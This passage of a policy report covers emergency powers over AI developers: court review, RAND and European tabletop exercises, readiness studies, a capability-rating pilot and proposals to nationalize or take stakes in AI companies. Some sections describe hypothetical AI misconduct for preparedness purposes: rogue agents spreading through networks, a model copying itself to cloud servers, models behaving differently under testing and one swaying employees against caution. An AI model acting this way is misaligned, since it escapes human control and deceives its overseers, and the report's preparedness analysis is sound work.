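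India also shows how separating the person who declares an emergency from the person who acts under it can fail. The president formally declared the emergency but in practice followed the prime minister. The Roman republic separated the roles more strictly for a time. A consul could name a dictator, normally someone else, for at most six months. That custom lasted about three centuries, until Sulla and Caesar used their armies to take the office. Bjørnskov and Voigt's earlier research suggests that governments declare fewer emergencies when declaring one is harder, which is some evidence for requiring another body's consent.

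Courts have stopped more American emergency measures than Congress has, including the steel seizure, the student loan cancellation and the tariffs. In each case the judges asked whether a statute allowed the measure. Judges seldom ask whether an emergency exists, and Diamond counts nearly 100 statutory powers that require only a declaration, so courts have little to test their use against. Diamond wants judges to demand evidence when the stated reason looks false. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), Braver and Somin call for new legislation and for courts that do not defer. Under stricter review, a judge may suspend a justified measure while the parties argue.

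Publishing the findings behind an emergency declaration does little by itself. Trump renewed the national energy emergency in January 2026 with no new explanation, while his administration was blocking wind farms that would have added to the energy supply. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, from the watchdog group POGO, recommends that each declaration include an account of the circumstances, an estimated duration and a list of planned actions. Such a record matters mostly because a court can use it later, as the judge in California did with the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic.

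All these reforms apply only to declared emergencies. Export controls and the Defense Production Act's priority orders need no declaration, so none of the proposals would have affected the June order that took two Anthropic models off the market. A limit that applied to the measure itself, such as any order that closes a model or takes over a data center, would be harder to avoid.

### When the power is an AI system

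When Truman returned the steel mills, the government no longer had them, but a government that takes over a frontier model can return the files and keep a copy. It may be impossible to verify that every copy is gone, and officials would still have whatever they had learned from using the model. The developer might also get back a model several months behind its competitors'.

An order to halt training gives the state nothing to keep, and the company can resume when the order lapses. The evidence for short time limits and outside renewal therefore applies fairly well to an order to stop, and much less well to an order to hand something over. Even a halt could be hard to end, because a dangerous training method, unlike a flood that recedes, remains dangerous once people know it. Officials could truthfully give the same reason at every renewal.

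Control of a highly capable AI system might also weaken the people who enforce the limits. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that AI could do enough of this work to make their refusal matter less. If that is right, the political restraint that Posner and Vermeule trust would fail when it was most needed, and so would Gross's judgment after the fact. Requiring an 80% vote would not stop a government that no longer had to obey the legislature. The argument depends on systems far more capable and reliable than a chatbot, and a government that acquired one would still need, for a while, the engineers and power companies that keep it running.

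It is safer to limit what the executive branch holds from the start. The developer or a separate agency could keep the weights and let officials use the model through an interface that logs each request, with access ending unless another body renews it. Officials would then have nothing to return when their access expired. This safeguard would still depend on the other body's independence, as India's check on emergency power depended on its president's in 1975. Leaving the system with its developer is also risky, because the company's executives would hold the power without facing a renewal vote.

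## Exercises and assessments of whether governments are ready

No government has yet faced the arrival of transformative AI, so nobody can judge readiness from experience. Researchers have instead run tabletop exercises, in which they give officials or experts an invented crisis and record what they decide. They have also written assessments that compare what a response would require with what the government has.

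### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND, an American research organization, runs exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. By about October 2025 it had played nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to RAND's Rich Girven, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

Each exercise lasts two hours. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that an imaginary staff has prepared, and recommend a course to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually getting worse, and the players discuss it and make a recommendation again.

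*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI system acting on its own, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilize against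 China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so the players looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

A week later in the scenario, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide, have begun to take over factories, and do not communicate. All four groups wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs the players split over whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks, so the government might be unable to reach the companies whose help it needed.

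The players also struggled with enforcement. Every group wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but the players did not know which systems were most exposed or how to reach the many companies that run them. They doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. A president with undisputed legal power to order one would have had the same problems. Smith and colleagues list seven issues on which the players' decisions depended. The legality of a shutdown is not among them, perhaps because it was assumed in the prepared options.

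The scenario also made the players' task easier by revealing after a week who was responsible. Real investigators might need much longer, and the players said a wrong guess in the meantime could have sent the navy toward Taiwan.

### A company that says it has built AGI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of another RAND scenario, set closer to the threshold of transformative AI. In the scenario, American intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

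The players first had to decide whether to believe the company, and they had no quick way to check. Their advice then depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favored aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

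Many players wanted to help AI companies go faster, with more capital, looser energy rules and access to classified data. This suggests that a government at the threshold of transformative AI may not try to stop AI development. But the scenario opened with a Chinese crash program, which framed everything after it as a race. The players might have given different advice if it had opened with a warning from the company's own safety staff.

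RAND has also run an exercise in which a pandemic begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran it ten times with 119 participants and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.

### Exercises with European and Canadian officials

In RAND's American exercises, analysts often played the officials. In a similar two-turn exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior government policymakers played cabinet members in each session. RAND Europe developed that exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

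*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and lets anyone download its weights. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that no longer helps once criminals can run the other model on their own machines.

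The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is probably the best evidence from any exercise that disagreement over a threshold delays action, because these officials hold the kind of jobs in which they would have to decide. They also found it awkward to act against a company that their government had promoted, since that meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. And they depended on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. They suggested making public funding and procurement contracts conditional on developers sharing more information.

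Canada held a full-day exercise in spring 2025, with participants from government, universities and business. The Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, organized it with the Canadian think tank CIGI, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

### Forty-three games about a race

Intelligence Rising covers years instead of days. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years, and each team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, openly or in secret. A facilitator works out the results, partly by rolling dice, and the game ends when somebody builds AI powerful enough to transform society.

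*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Government teams mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were pursuing the most powerful systems. Governments that acted firmly early on sometimes lost focus in later turns.

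American teams seldom took over a company outright. Attempts usually came late in the game and often ended in a partnership in which the company kept the final decision on releasing its system. Teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, apparently because the companies had by then become too rich and influential. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone often broke it in secret.

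No team delayed its most advanced system because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The players knew about the risk, and in at least 25 of the games most of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. However, they were playing to win and, unlike a company's real executives, would not have to live with the result.

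The other lessons deserve less weight. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the rules partly explain why governments in the game are slow. Facilitators also made American attempts at nationalization pass extra tests, representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and drew the lessons, and they had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The groups that played came from companies, universities, think tanks and training courses, and the published breakdown has no category for governments.

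*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises that they ran while preparing it. In one of its two endings, the president uses the DPA to close the projects of the trailing American companies and transfer most of their computing power to the leader. This is a single story the team found plausible, and the scenario doesn't report how often players in the exercises chose such a step. It also leaves out the lawsuit, in which the trailing companies would have a strong argument that an allocation order can't force them out of business for a competitor's benefit.

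### What the players never face

Nobody in these exercises could refuse an order and take the government to court. In RAND's AGI scenario, the company even asked Washington for help. The disputes of 2026 suggest that a real president would spend much of their time dealing with a developer's lawyers, which a two-hour exercise is too short to include.

The players also faced no consequences for mistakes. Someone who recommends cutting off a dozen data centers in a game does not have to explain a week later why hospitals lost their records over a false alarm. Players may therefore be bolder than real officials. They may also be more cautious, because people who feel real fear may accept measures they would reject in an exercise.

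RAND's method asks players which capabilities and plans they wish they had, so every exercise ends with a list of things to buy or write. The list can't show which items would have changed the outcome. Smith and colleagues plan to test this by repeating the scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as fast attribution of the attack. If the players made the same decisions, those capabilities would be less useful than they seemed.

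A government learns more from failing an exercise than from doing well in one. If experienced people do not know what to switch off during a calm exercise, they are unlikely to know during an attack. If they do well, it may only be because the exercise happened to simulate a crisis they could handle. Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 pandemic exercise, simulated influenza, but the pandemic that arrived in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus.

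### Written assessments from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 study by Wasil and colleagues was an early attempt to assess the American government's readiness without a role-playing exercise. Its three scenarios were a model that speeds up its own developer's research, a foreign actor who steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, the study examined how federal agencies would detect the threat, what they could do about it, and where the gaps were. It noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. It also proposed an AI emergency response unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president's security advisers. The warning system that the Super Intelligence Force wants to build in 2026 would do part of that job.

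METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to the early speed-up the study imagined, so that part of the scenario no longer seems hypothetical. In the scenario, the new model also wins the trust of many employees with useful discoveries and helps its allies in the company argue against colleagues who want more caution. If that happened, the employee interviews that Wasil and colleagues recommend would collect opinions that the model had helped to form.

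Later assessments found many of the same gaps. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) called the Trump administration's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but only a high-level blueprint that left open how it would be carried out and under what authority.

Loss of control has received the most specialized attention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND Europe study, found that governments and developers lack a shared framework for analyzing the danger, agreed warning signs, and a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends largely on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently during testing. The usual containment methods may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

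In October 2025, RAND researchers published an outline of a response plan for a loss-of-control incident. Mengesha and colleagues cite it as work that covers one kind of crisis in depth and leaves out the others. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from cases in which they could not regain it at all. Emergency powers are useful mainly in the first. For the second, he argues, governments have to invest in resilience now, so that an uncontrolled system would have less to attack.

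The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the British government lacked the emergency powers it would need. TIME reported that the centre made 34 proposals for the government's planned AI bill. They included powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to a model in an emergency, a duty to report serious security incidents, and regular exercises.

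This seems at odds with the Civil Contingencies Act, which already lets ministers do almost anything in an emergency. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the centre's report, worries about relying on laws that are 20 or 50 years old and were never meant for AI. He told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". His argument is more about enforcement than legality, since an emergency regulation has no effect until someone at the company has received it and knows how to carry it out. Shaffer Shane also accepts that Britain will not prevent the release of dangerous models, and his proposals would do little about a laboratory that does not release its best model.

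### Rating capabilities against 28 crises

All this work starts from a few hand-picked crises. Mengesha and colleagues tried to reduce that dependence in an August 2026 pilot study. They borrowed an approach from defense planners, who cannot predict the next war and so ask which capabilities would be useful in many different wars.

One collection of scenarios covers four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. Each class has three features with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations per class and 32 in all. For loss of control, the features are whether few or many people have the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. The finished collection has 28 scenarios. It was designed to avoid the bias of an older American set, in which 12 of 15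 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

They also listed 65 government capabilities. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

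The rater then scores the measure on two three-point scales. Effectiveness (E) runs from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (a change in the course of the crisis). Externalities (X) covers the harm the measure itself causes, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger).

The answers depend on when the government acts, so the raters divide each scenario into points in time. Suppose a model copies itself to rented cloud computers on day 0. The developer notices on day 2 and tells the government on day 5. On day 8 the copies are still with two cloud providers, but by day 12 they are with dozens. The government could first cut off the computers on day 5, when it knows of the problem and can reach the copies. The raters judge the cutoff's effectiveness, necessity and externalities as of that day. They then ask whether an unprepared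 government could have arranged the cutoff by day 8, the last point before the measure gets worse. If it could not, the capability fails the second gate.

Once the ratings are done, a government can apply whichever rule fits its attitude to risk. Each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which that capability satisfies the rule.

| Rule | When a capability counts | Condition |
|---|---|---|
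| No regret | It helps and does no severe harm | Applicable, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm | E = 3, X ≤ 2 |
| Do no harm | It helps and costs only money and effort | E ≥ 2, X = 1 |
| Load-bearing | It helps and has no substitute | Necessary, E ≥ 2 |
| Worst case | It helps and has no substitute in a crisis that threatens human existence | Necessary, E ≥ 2, existential scenario |

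### What the pilot found and how far to trust it

Mobilizing institutions and joint international action scored highest under most scoring rules, since coordination helps in nearly every crisis. But coordination rarely ends a crisis, and under the rule that counted only decisive responses, mobilizing institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system rose to 32%, the highest score.

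Twelve of the 13 capabilities that the team rated would need preparation. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyber crises. Four of the 13 capabilities were useful only in crises that threatened human existence, and all four were forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

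When responding to a loss-of-control scenario requires 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, even good preparation may fail. If each capability independently has a 90% chance of working, all 12 work only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the time. At 95% each, all 12 work 54% of the time. A government that spent its whole budget perfecting three of them would gain little.

By contrast, none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable in a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". Mengesha and colleagues suggest that their list may have a gap, or that the scenario may not be a problem for emergency response. If it isn't, a government could have an excellent emergency response system and still have no way to deal with a company that reaches transformative AI first without attacking anyone.

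The figures rest on very few judgments, since the research team rated each of the 13 capabilities at most twice, and it describes its collection of assessments as "arguably underpowered and limited". The count of 12 may also be too high, because a capability counts as necessary if other measures that depend on it would fail without it. Four capabilities that depend on one another in sequence would then count as four necessary ones, and their chances of failure would not be independent. On the other hand, the raters assumed a generally competent government when they judged what it could improvise, and a real one might manage less.

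The pilot supports the exercises' finding that governments could not improvise much of what they need, but less strongly than it appears to. The team drew some of the capabilities in the pilot from earlier response plans, including the RAND outline and the 2024 federal study, so it was partly testing the same ideas. For now, the pilot can show at most that the method works on a small scale. A full version would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairings with five answers each, so one rater would have to give as many as 9,100 answers. The team tried using language models as raters, but thinks someone must first check their answers against those of experts.

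### Britain's capability test

In its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, the UK government set out how it would measure and strengthen the country's ability to cope with emergencies. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the UK's response capabilities. For the first time, outsiders or colleagues assigned to find weaknesses challenged the results, a practice called red-teaming. The Cabinet Office led the work with support from the Government Office for Science.

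The assessment has no set of AI crises to test those capabilities against. Britain's risk register treats AI as a slow influence on other dangers, so Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the government's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. But in June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five possible AI futures for 2030. Every scenario in the pilot could occur in at least two of these futures, so ministers would have trouble dismissing the scenarios as outside what their own experts think possible.

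Two of the pilot's recommendations would cost very little. A government could name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis now, and it could check which officials already have working contacts at the developers, cloud providers and foreign regulators they would have to call. Chatham House's study of past crises found that governments usually built such networks during the crisis. Britain has not yet named a department to determine which capabilities it would need in an AI crisis.

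## Proposals to nationalize AI developers or merge them into a joint project

A handful of companies already have most of the models, chips and experts that a government would lack in an AI crisis. Some politicians and writers therefore want the state to take control of those companies. Strict nationalization makes the state the owner. Soft nationalization leaves the owners in place and gives the state control through contracts, security rules, board seats or some of the shares. A joint project merges the work of several companies, or several countries, into one program.

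The table lists the options from lightest to heaviest. The times are rough estimates, based on past cases, for an American government in a hurry.

| Option | What the state would get | Legal step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules and contracts | Some say over release, secrecy and who may work on a model | The company's consent | Days for a promise, a year or more for clearances |
| Government shares | Money, and sometimes votes or a veto | The company's consent, and probably an act of Congress | Weeks to more than a year |
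| Regulated utility | Power over prices, customers and new facilities | A statute and a regulator | Usually years |
| Public-private consortium | One program that the state funds and steers | Contracts and protection from antitrust suits | About a year |
| Full seizure | Weights, chips and buildings | A statute, and compensation | Days, once the statute exists |
| International project | A share in a common program | An agreement among states, and money from each | A year or two |

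### Control by contract

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay, argues that a secret government program like the Manhattan Project would not suit an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that the US government will gradually tighten its control as security concerns grow.

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). OpenAI delayed the wide release. In the same month an export order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market. For a few weeks, officials largely decided who could use the best models of two leading developers, and they didn't need a new law to do so.

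Deeper control takes longer because it depends on people. The Pentagon needed 18 months to vet Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance, and the government normally grants personal clearances only to citizens. A rule that only cleared staff may handle a model's weights would immediately shut out many of the researchers. Contracts also bind a company only to terms it accepts. A clause could require government evaluators to approve each large training run, but a company could refuse to sign it, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

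### Government shares in AI companies

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). On June 18, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced a much more ambitious bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

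The stock would go into a public fund. The president would nominate a commission of seven from a list drawn up by Congress, and the commission would vote the shares and could block company decisions. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimated that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. But several of these companies make no profit, and a fund holding their stock would have to sell shares to pay a dividend. When Fortune (2026) asked about this, Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on the stock: "We're not buying it. We're getting it."

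BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares and had proposed that its rivals do the same. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. The talks had already lasted more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Trump was still noncommittal in the autumn, telling TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

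The government can move faster when a company depends on it. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign. Fifteen days later the government announced that it would take a stake of about 10% in the company. The government paid with money that Intel was already due to receive, $5.7 billion in grants for chip factories and $3.2 billion from a military chip program.

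### Are the shareholdings legal?

The administration has made about 30 such deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, though Congress has authorized only a handful of agencies to own stock. The article does not name the Pentagon among them, yet the Pentagon has acquired 15% of MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, for $400 million, as well as 10% of Trilogy Metals and 40% of a smelting venture. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) finds that the Pentagon never stated a legal basis and that the likely legal bases fail.

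The most likely legal basis for the government to buy shares in a company is Title III, the financial-aid part of the Defense Production Act (DPA). E&E News' *Trump’s mineral megadeal is bypassing US laws* reports that the MP Materials deal relied on a rarely used part of the act to avoid ordinary procurement rules. The DPA lets officials buy industrial resources and critical technology, but a share in a company is arguably neither. The reasoning of the Supreme Court's tariff ruling also supports critics of such purchases, because Congress has expressly allowed only a few agencies to buy stock.

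The government's best defense of its equity stakes is that it can make any contract a statute doesn't forbid. Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals* (2026) identifies the Government Corporation Control Act as the clearest limit on this freedom. The Act forbids an agency to create or acquire a corporation to act as a government agency unless Congress has specifically authorized it. The article concludes that minority stakes comply, because the Justice Department says an agency hasn't acquired a company "unless it holds an ownership interest or exercises legal control". But a minority stake is an ownership interest, so this wording offers less protection than it seems to. A better argument is that Intel and MP Materials still act as private companies. An AI developer that the state had taken over to do government work would come much closer to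 violating the Act.

Few people can challenge these deals, because the companies agreed to them. Intel's shareholders have sued, claiming the government had no right to demand stock in return for grants. Senator Roger Wicker, a Republican who supports limited use of such stakes, has pressed the Pentagon to give Congress its legal opinions, according to Breaking Defense. The House bill to renew the DPA would restrict the use of the act's resources to buy shares (*DPA Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments*, 2026).

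Title III would be an especially weak legal basis for a government stake in a leading AI developer. It is meant for production that private investors won't finance, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. OpenAI's offer of a gift would avoid that problem, but a public fund that paid dividends would still probably need an act of Congress.

### What a stake would be worth in an emergency

Unlike a 5% stake, a golden share might let a government stop a training run, because it carries a veto over named decisions whatever its size. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm. That took 18 months from the original bid, and the government had leverage only because the buyer was foreign. A golden share in an AI developer would need the owners' consent or a statute, but once it existed, an official could use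 it within hours.

Ownership could also make officials more reluctant to act. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) suspect that companies offer shares because they expect favorable policies in return. They would rather tax the industry's energy use and have governments build public AI models. If a halt cut OpenAI's value in half, a 5% public stake would lose about $21 billion. The fund in Senator Sanders's bill, which would pay dividends to every voter, would lose $3.5 trillion in a similar fall across the industry. Its seven commissioners would have the legal power to order a halt but a strong financial reason to avoid it.

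### AI developers as utilities

*What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, a survey of the options published by The Atlantic in April 2026, reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman have publicly discussed the possibility that governments will treat AI as a regulated utility or nationalized infrastructure. In 2024, law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued for applying the older law of railroads and power companies to AI, including rules that require a company to serve all customers on equal terms.

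Utility rules on prices and access would do little about an unreleased model. A more useful part of utility law is the certificate that a company often needs before it can build a pipeline or power line. A similar certificate for very large training runs would let a regulator block a run without anyone declaring an emergency.

Congress would have to create both the rule and the regulator. The Federal Communications Commission opened in July 1934, three weeks after President Roosevelt signed the law that created it, but it inherited the staff and files of an older radio commission. The nearest equivalent of that commission for AI is the Commerce Department's small group of evaluators. Without a larger body to absorb, a new regulator would probably spend all of a 26-week window hiring.

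### One national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he predicted that US officials would be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a government AGI project, and that the government would be running some form of one by 2027 or 2028. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily rather than be literally expropriated, in a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Officials are now asking that question, but the Trump administration's arrangements, a voluntary accord and a task force, are still far from the project he described.

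Five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The plan was more modest than that name suggests. It called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a DX rating, the highest priority under the DPA, for what they needed. The Pentagon could assign the rating without a new law, and Congress could fund contracts within months. But such a program would speed up development, leaving less time to decide whether to stop.

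A real merger would be slower. Federal antitrust officials could decline to oppose it, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, so the companies would want Congress to exempt them. The closest precedent is Comsat, the company that ran America's part of the first satellite communications network. President Kennedy proposed it in February 1962 and signed the law that August, after a filibuster in the Senate. Telephone and telegraph companies were entitled to half the shares, and the president appointed three of the 15 directors. Comsat was formed in February 1963, a year after Kennedy's proposal, even though it had no rival teams, models or computing clusters to combine.

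*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, objects that an AI Manhattan Project assumes rivals will accept lasting inferiority. They expect China to respond with spying, sabotage and perhaps attacks on data centers, which are too big and too hot to hide from satellites. A rival that feared falling permanently behind would have the same reason to sabotage a private company, so the objection is mostly to racing, whoever owns the laboratory. But a declared state project would leave little doubt about the government's intentions, and a single site would be easier to attack than several.

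Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A very important difference for a takeover is that in 1942 the government was the only customer for an atomic bomb and paid for nearly all the work, whereas an AI project would begin by taking a product away from its existing customers.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, asked in 2024 whether there should be just one Western AGI project. Merging the companies would end the race among them but might alarm China into moving faster. The effect on security was unclear, because a single project would be easier to guard but more tempting to steal from. They worried most about power, because competing developers limit one another, while whoever controlled a single project would have no comparable rival at home. They tentatively concluded that a merger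 would do more harm than good.

The argument against a merger is weaker if the leading companies are so close together that none dares to pause. Even then, a government that wants only a pause doesn't need a merger. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would let the companies pause together while each kept its own models and staff.

### Seizure and the price of it

Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that nationalization would follow if Silicon Valley took people's office jobs while refusing to help the military (Futurism quotes him in much rougher terms). In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) made the case for a government takeover if investors abandon the two companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed a bill under which the Energy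 Department would study nationalization as one way to manage superintelligence.

Opponents of state control include free-market and left-leaning writers. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that every major technological revolution prompts calls for sweeping political control. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for accepting government shareholdings after years of calling Democrats socialists.

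Ackerman, a national security journalist, goes furthest in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), which calls for the government to use the DPA to take AI companies from their owners without payment. Current law allows neither seizure without payment nor the use of the DPA to seize companies. Title II of the original act did let the president requisition private property that he deemed necessary for national defense, as Schadlow describes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. The need had to be urgent, and owners were entitled to payment. An owner who disputed the government's price received 75% of it at once and could sue for the rest. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress dropped Title II at the act's first renewal in 1953, together with the powers over wages, prices and consumer credit.

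The Selective Service Act of 1948 still gives the president a narrower power to take possession of a plant if its owner refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. The government could try to use this power against a developer that refused to supply the Pentagon, but a judge would first have to accept that a model is an article and that a laboratory is a plant. The power wouldn't cover a seizure meant to stop research. The president would need a new statute for that, and acting without one would repeat Truman's mistake of seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress.

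A government can seize companies very quickly if a statute is already in place. In August 1916, Congress authorized the president to take over transport systems in wartime. President Woodrow Wilson used the law on December 26, 1917, and the government was running the railroads two days later. Congress didn't settle how to pay the owners until March 1918, and the government returned the railroads in 1920. Britain had no such statute ready when it decided to nationalize Northern Rock, a failing mortgage bank, in February 2008. The government introduced a bill on a Tuesday and owned the bank by that Friday, though it had already been supporting the bank for five months.

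The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the clause, so a developer could claim payment for its model weights. However, the government may pay after the seizure. If a statute authorizes the seizure and the owner can sue for compensation, courts will normally let the seizure go ahead, so a dispute over price need not delay it.

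The price is the bigger obstacle. Owners are entitled to fair market value, which for OpenAI alone was $852 billion in March, more than the $700 billion that the Treasury requested for the 2008 bank rescue. Officials could not reduce what they owe by driving the price down first, because courts in land cases ignore changes in value that the government's own project has caused. Britain paid Northern Rock's shareholders nothing, after an independent valuer found that their shares would have been worthless without state support. If investors abandoned a developer, as Schneier and Sanders imagine, the state could buy it cheaply, but near the threshold of transformative AI investors would probably be willing to pay more than ever.

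A temporary takeover costs less than a permanent one, but the government must pay more than rent. During the Second World War the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha for several years. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owners compensation for lost customers as well as rent. An AI developer that had to stop serving the public for six months during a takeover would have a similar but far larger claim.

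Ordering a developer to stop could cost the government almost nothing, which would give a finance ministry good reason to prefer a halt to a takeover. The owners of the gold mines that the government closed in 1942 received no compensation, because the Supreme Court found that closing the mines did not amount to taking them. A developer would argue that a ban on its main product destroys nearly all its value, and it might win some compensation if the ban lasted for years. For a halt of a few months, the precedent favors the government.

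### Whether the state can seize know-how

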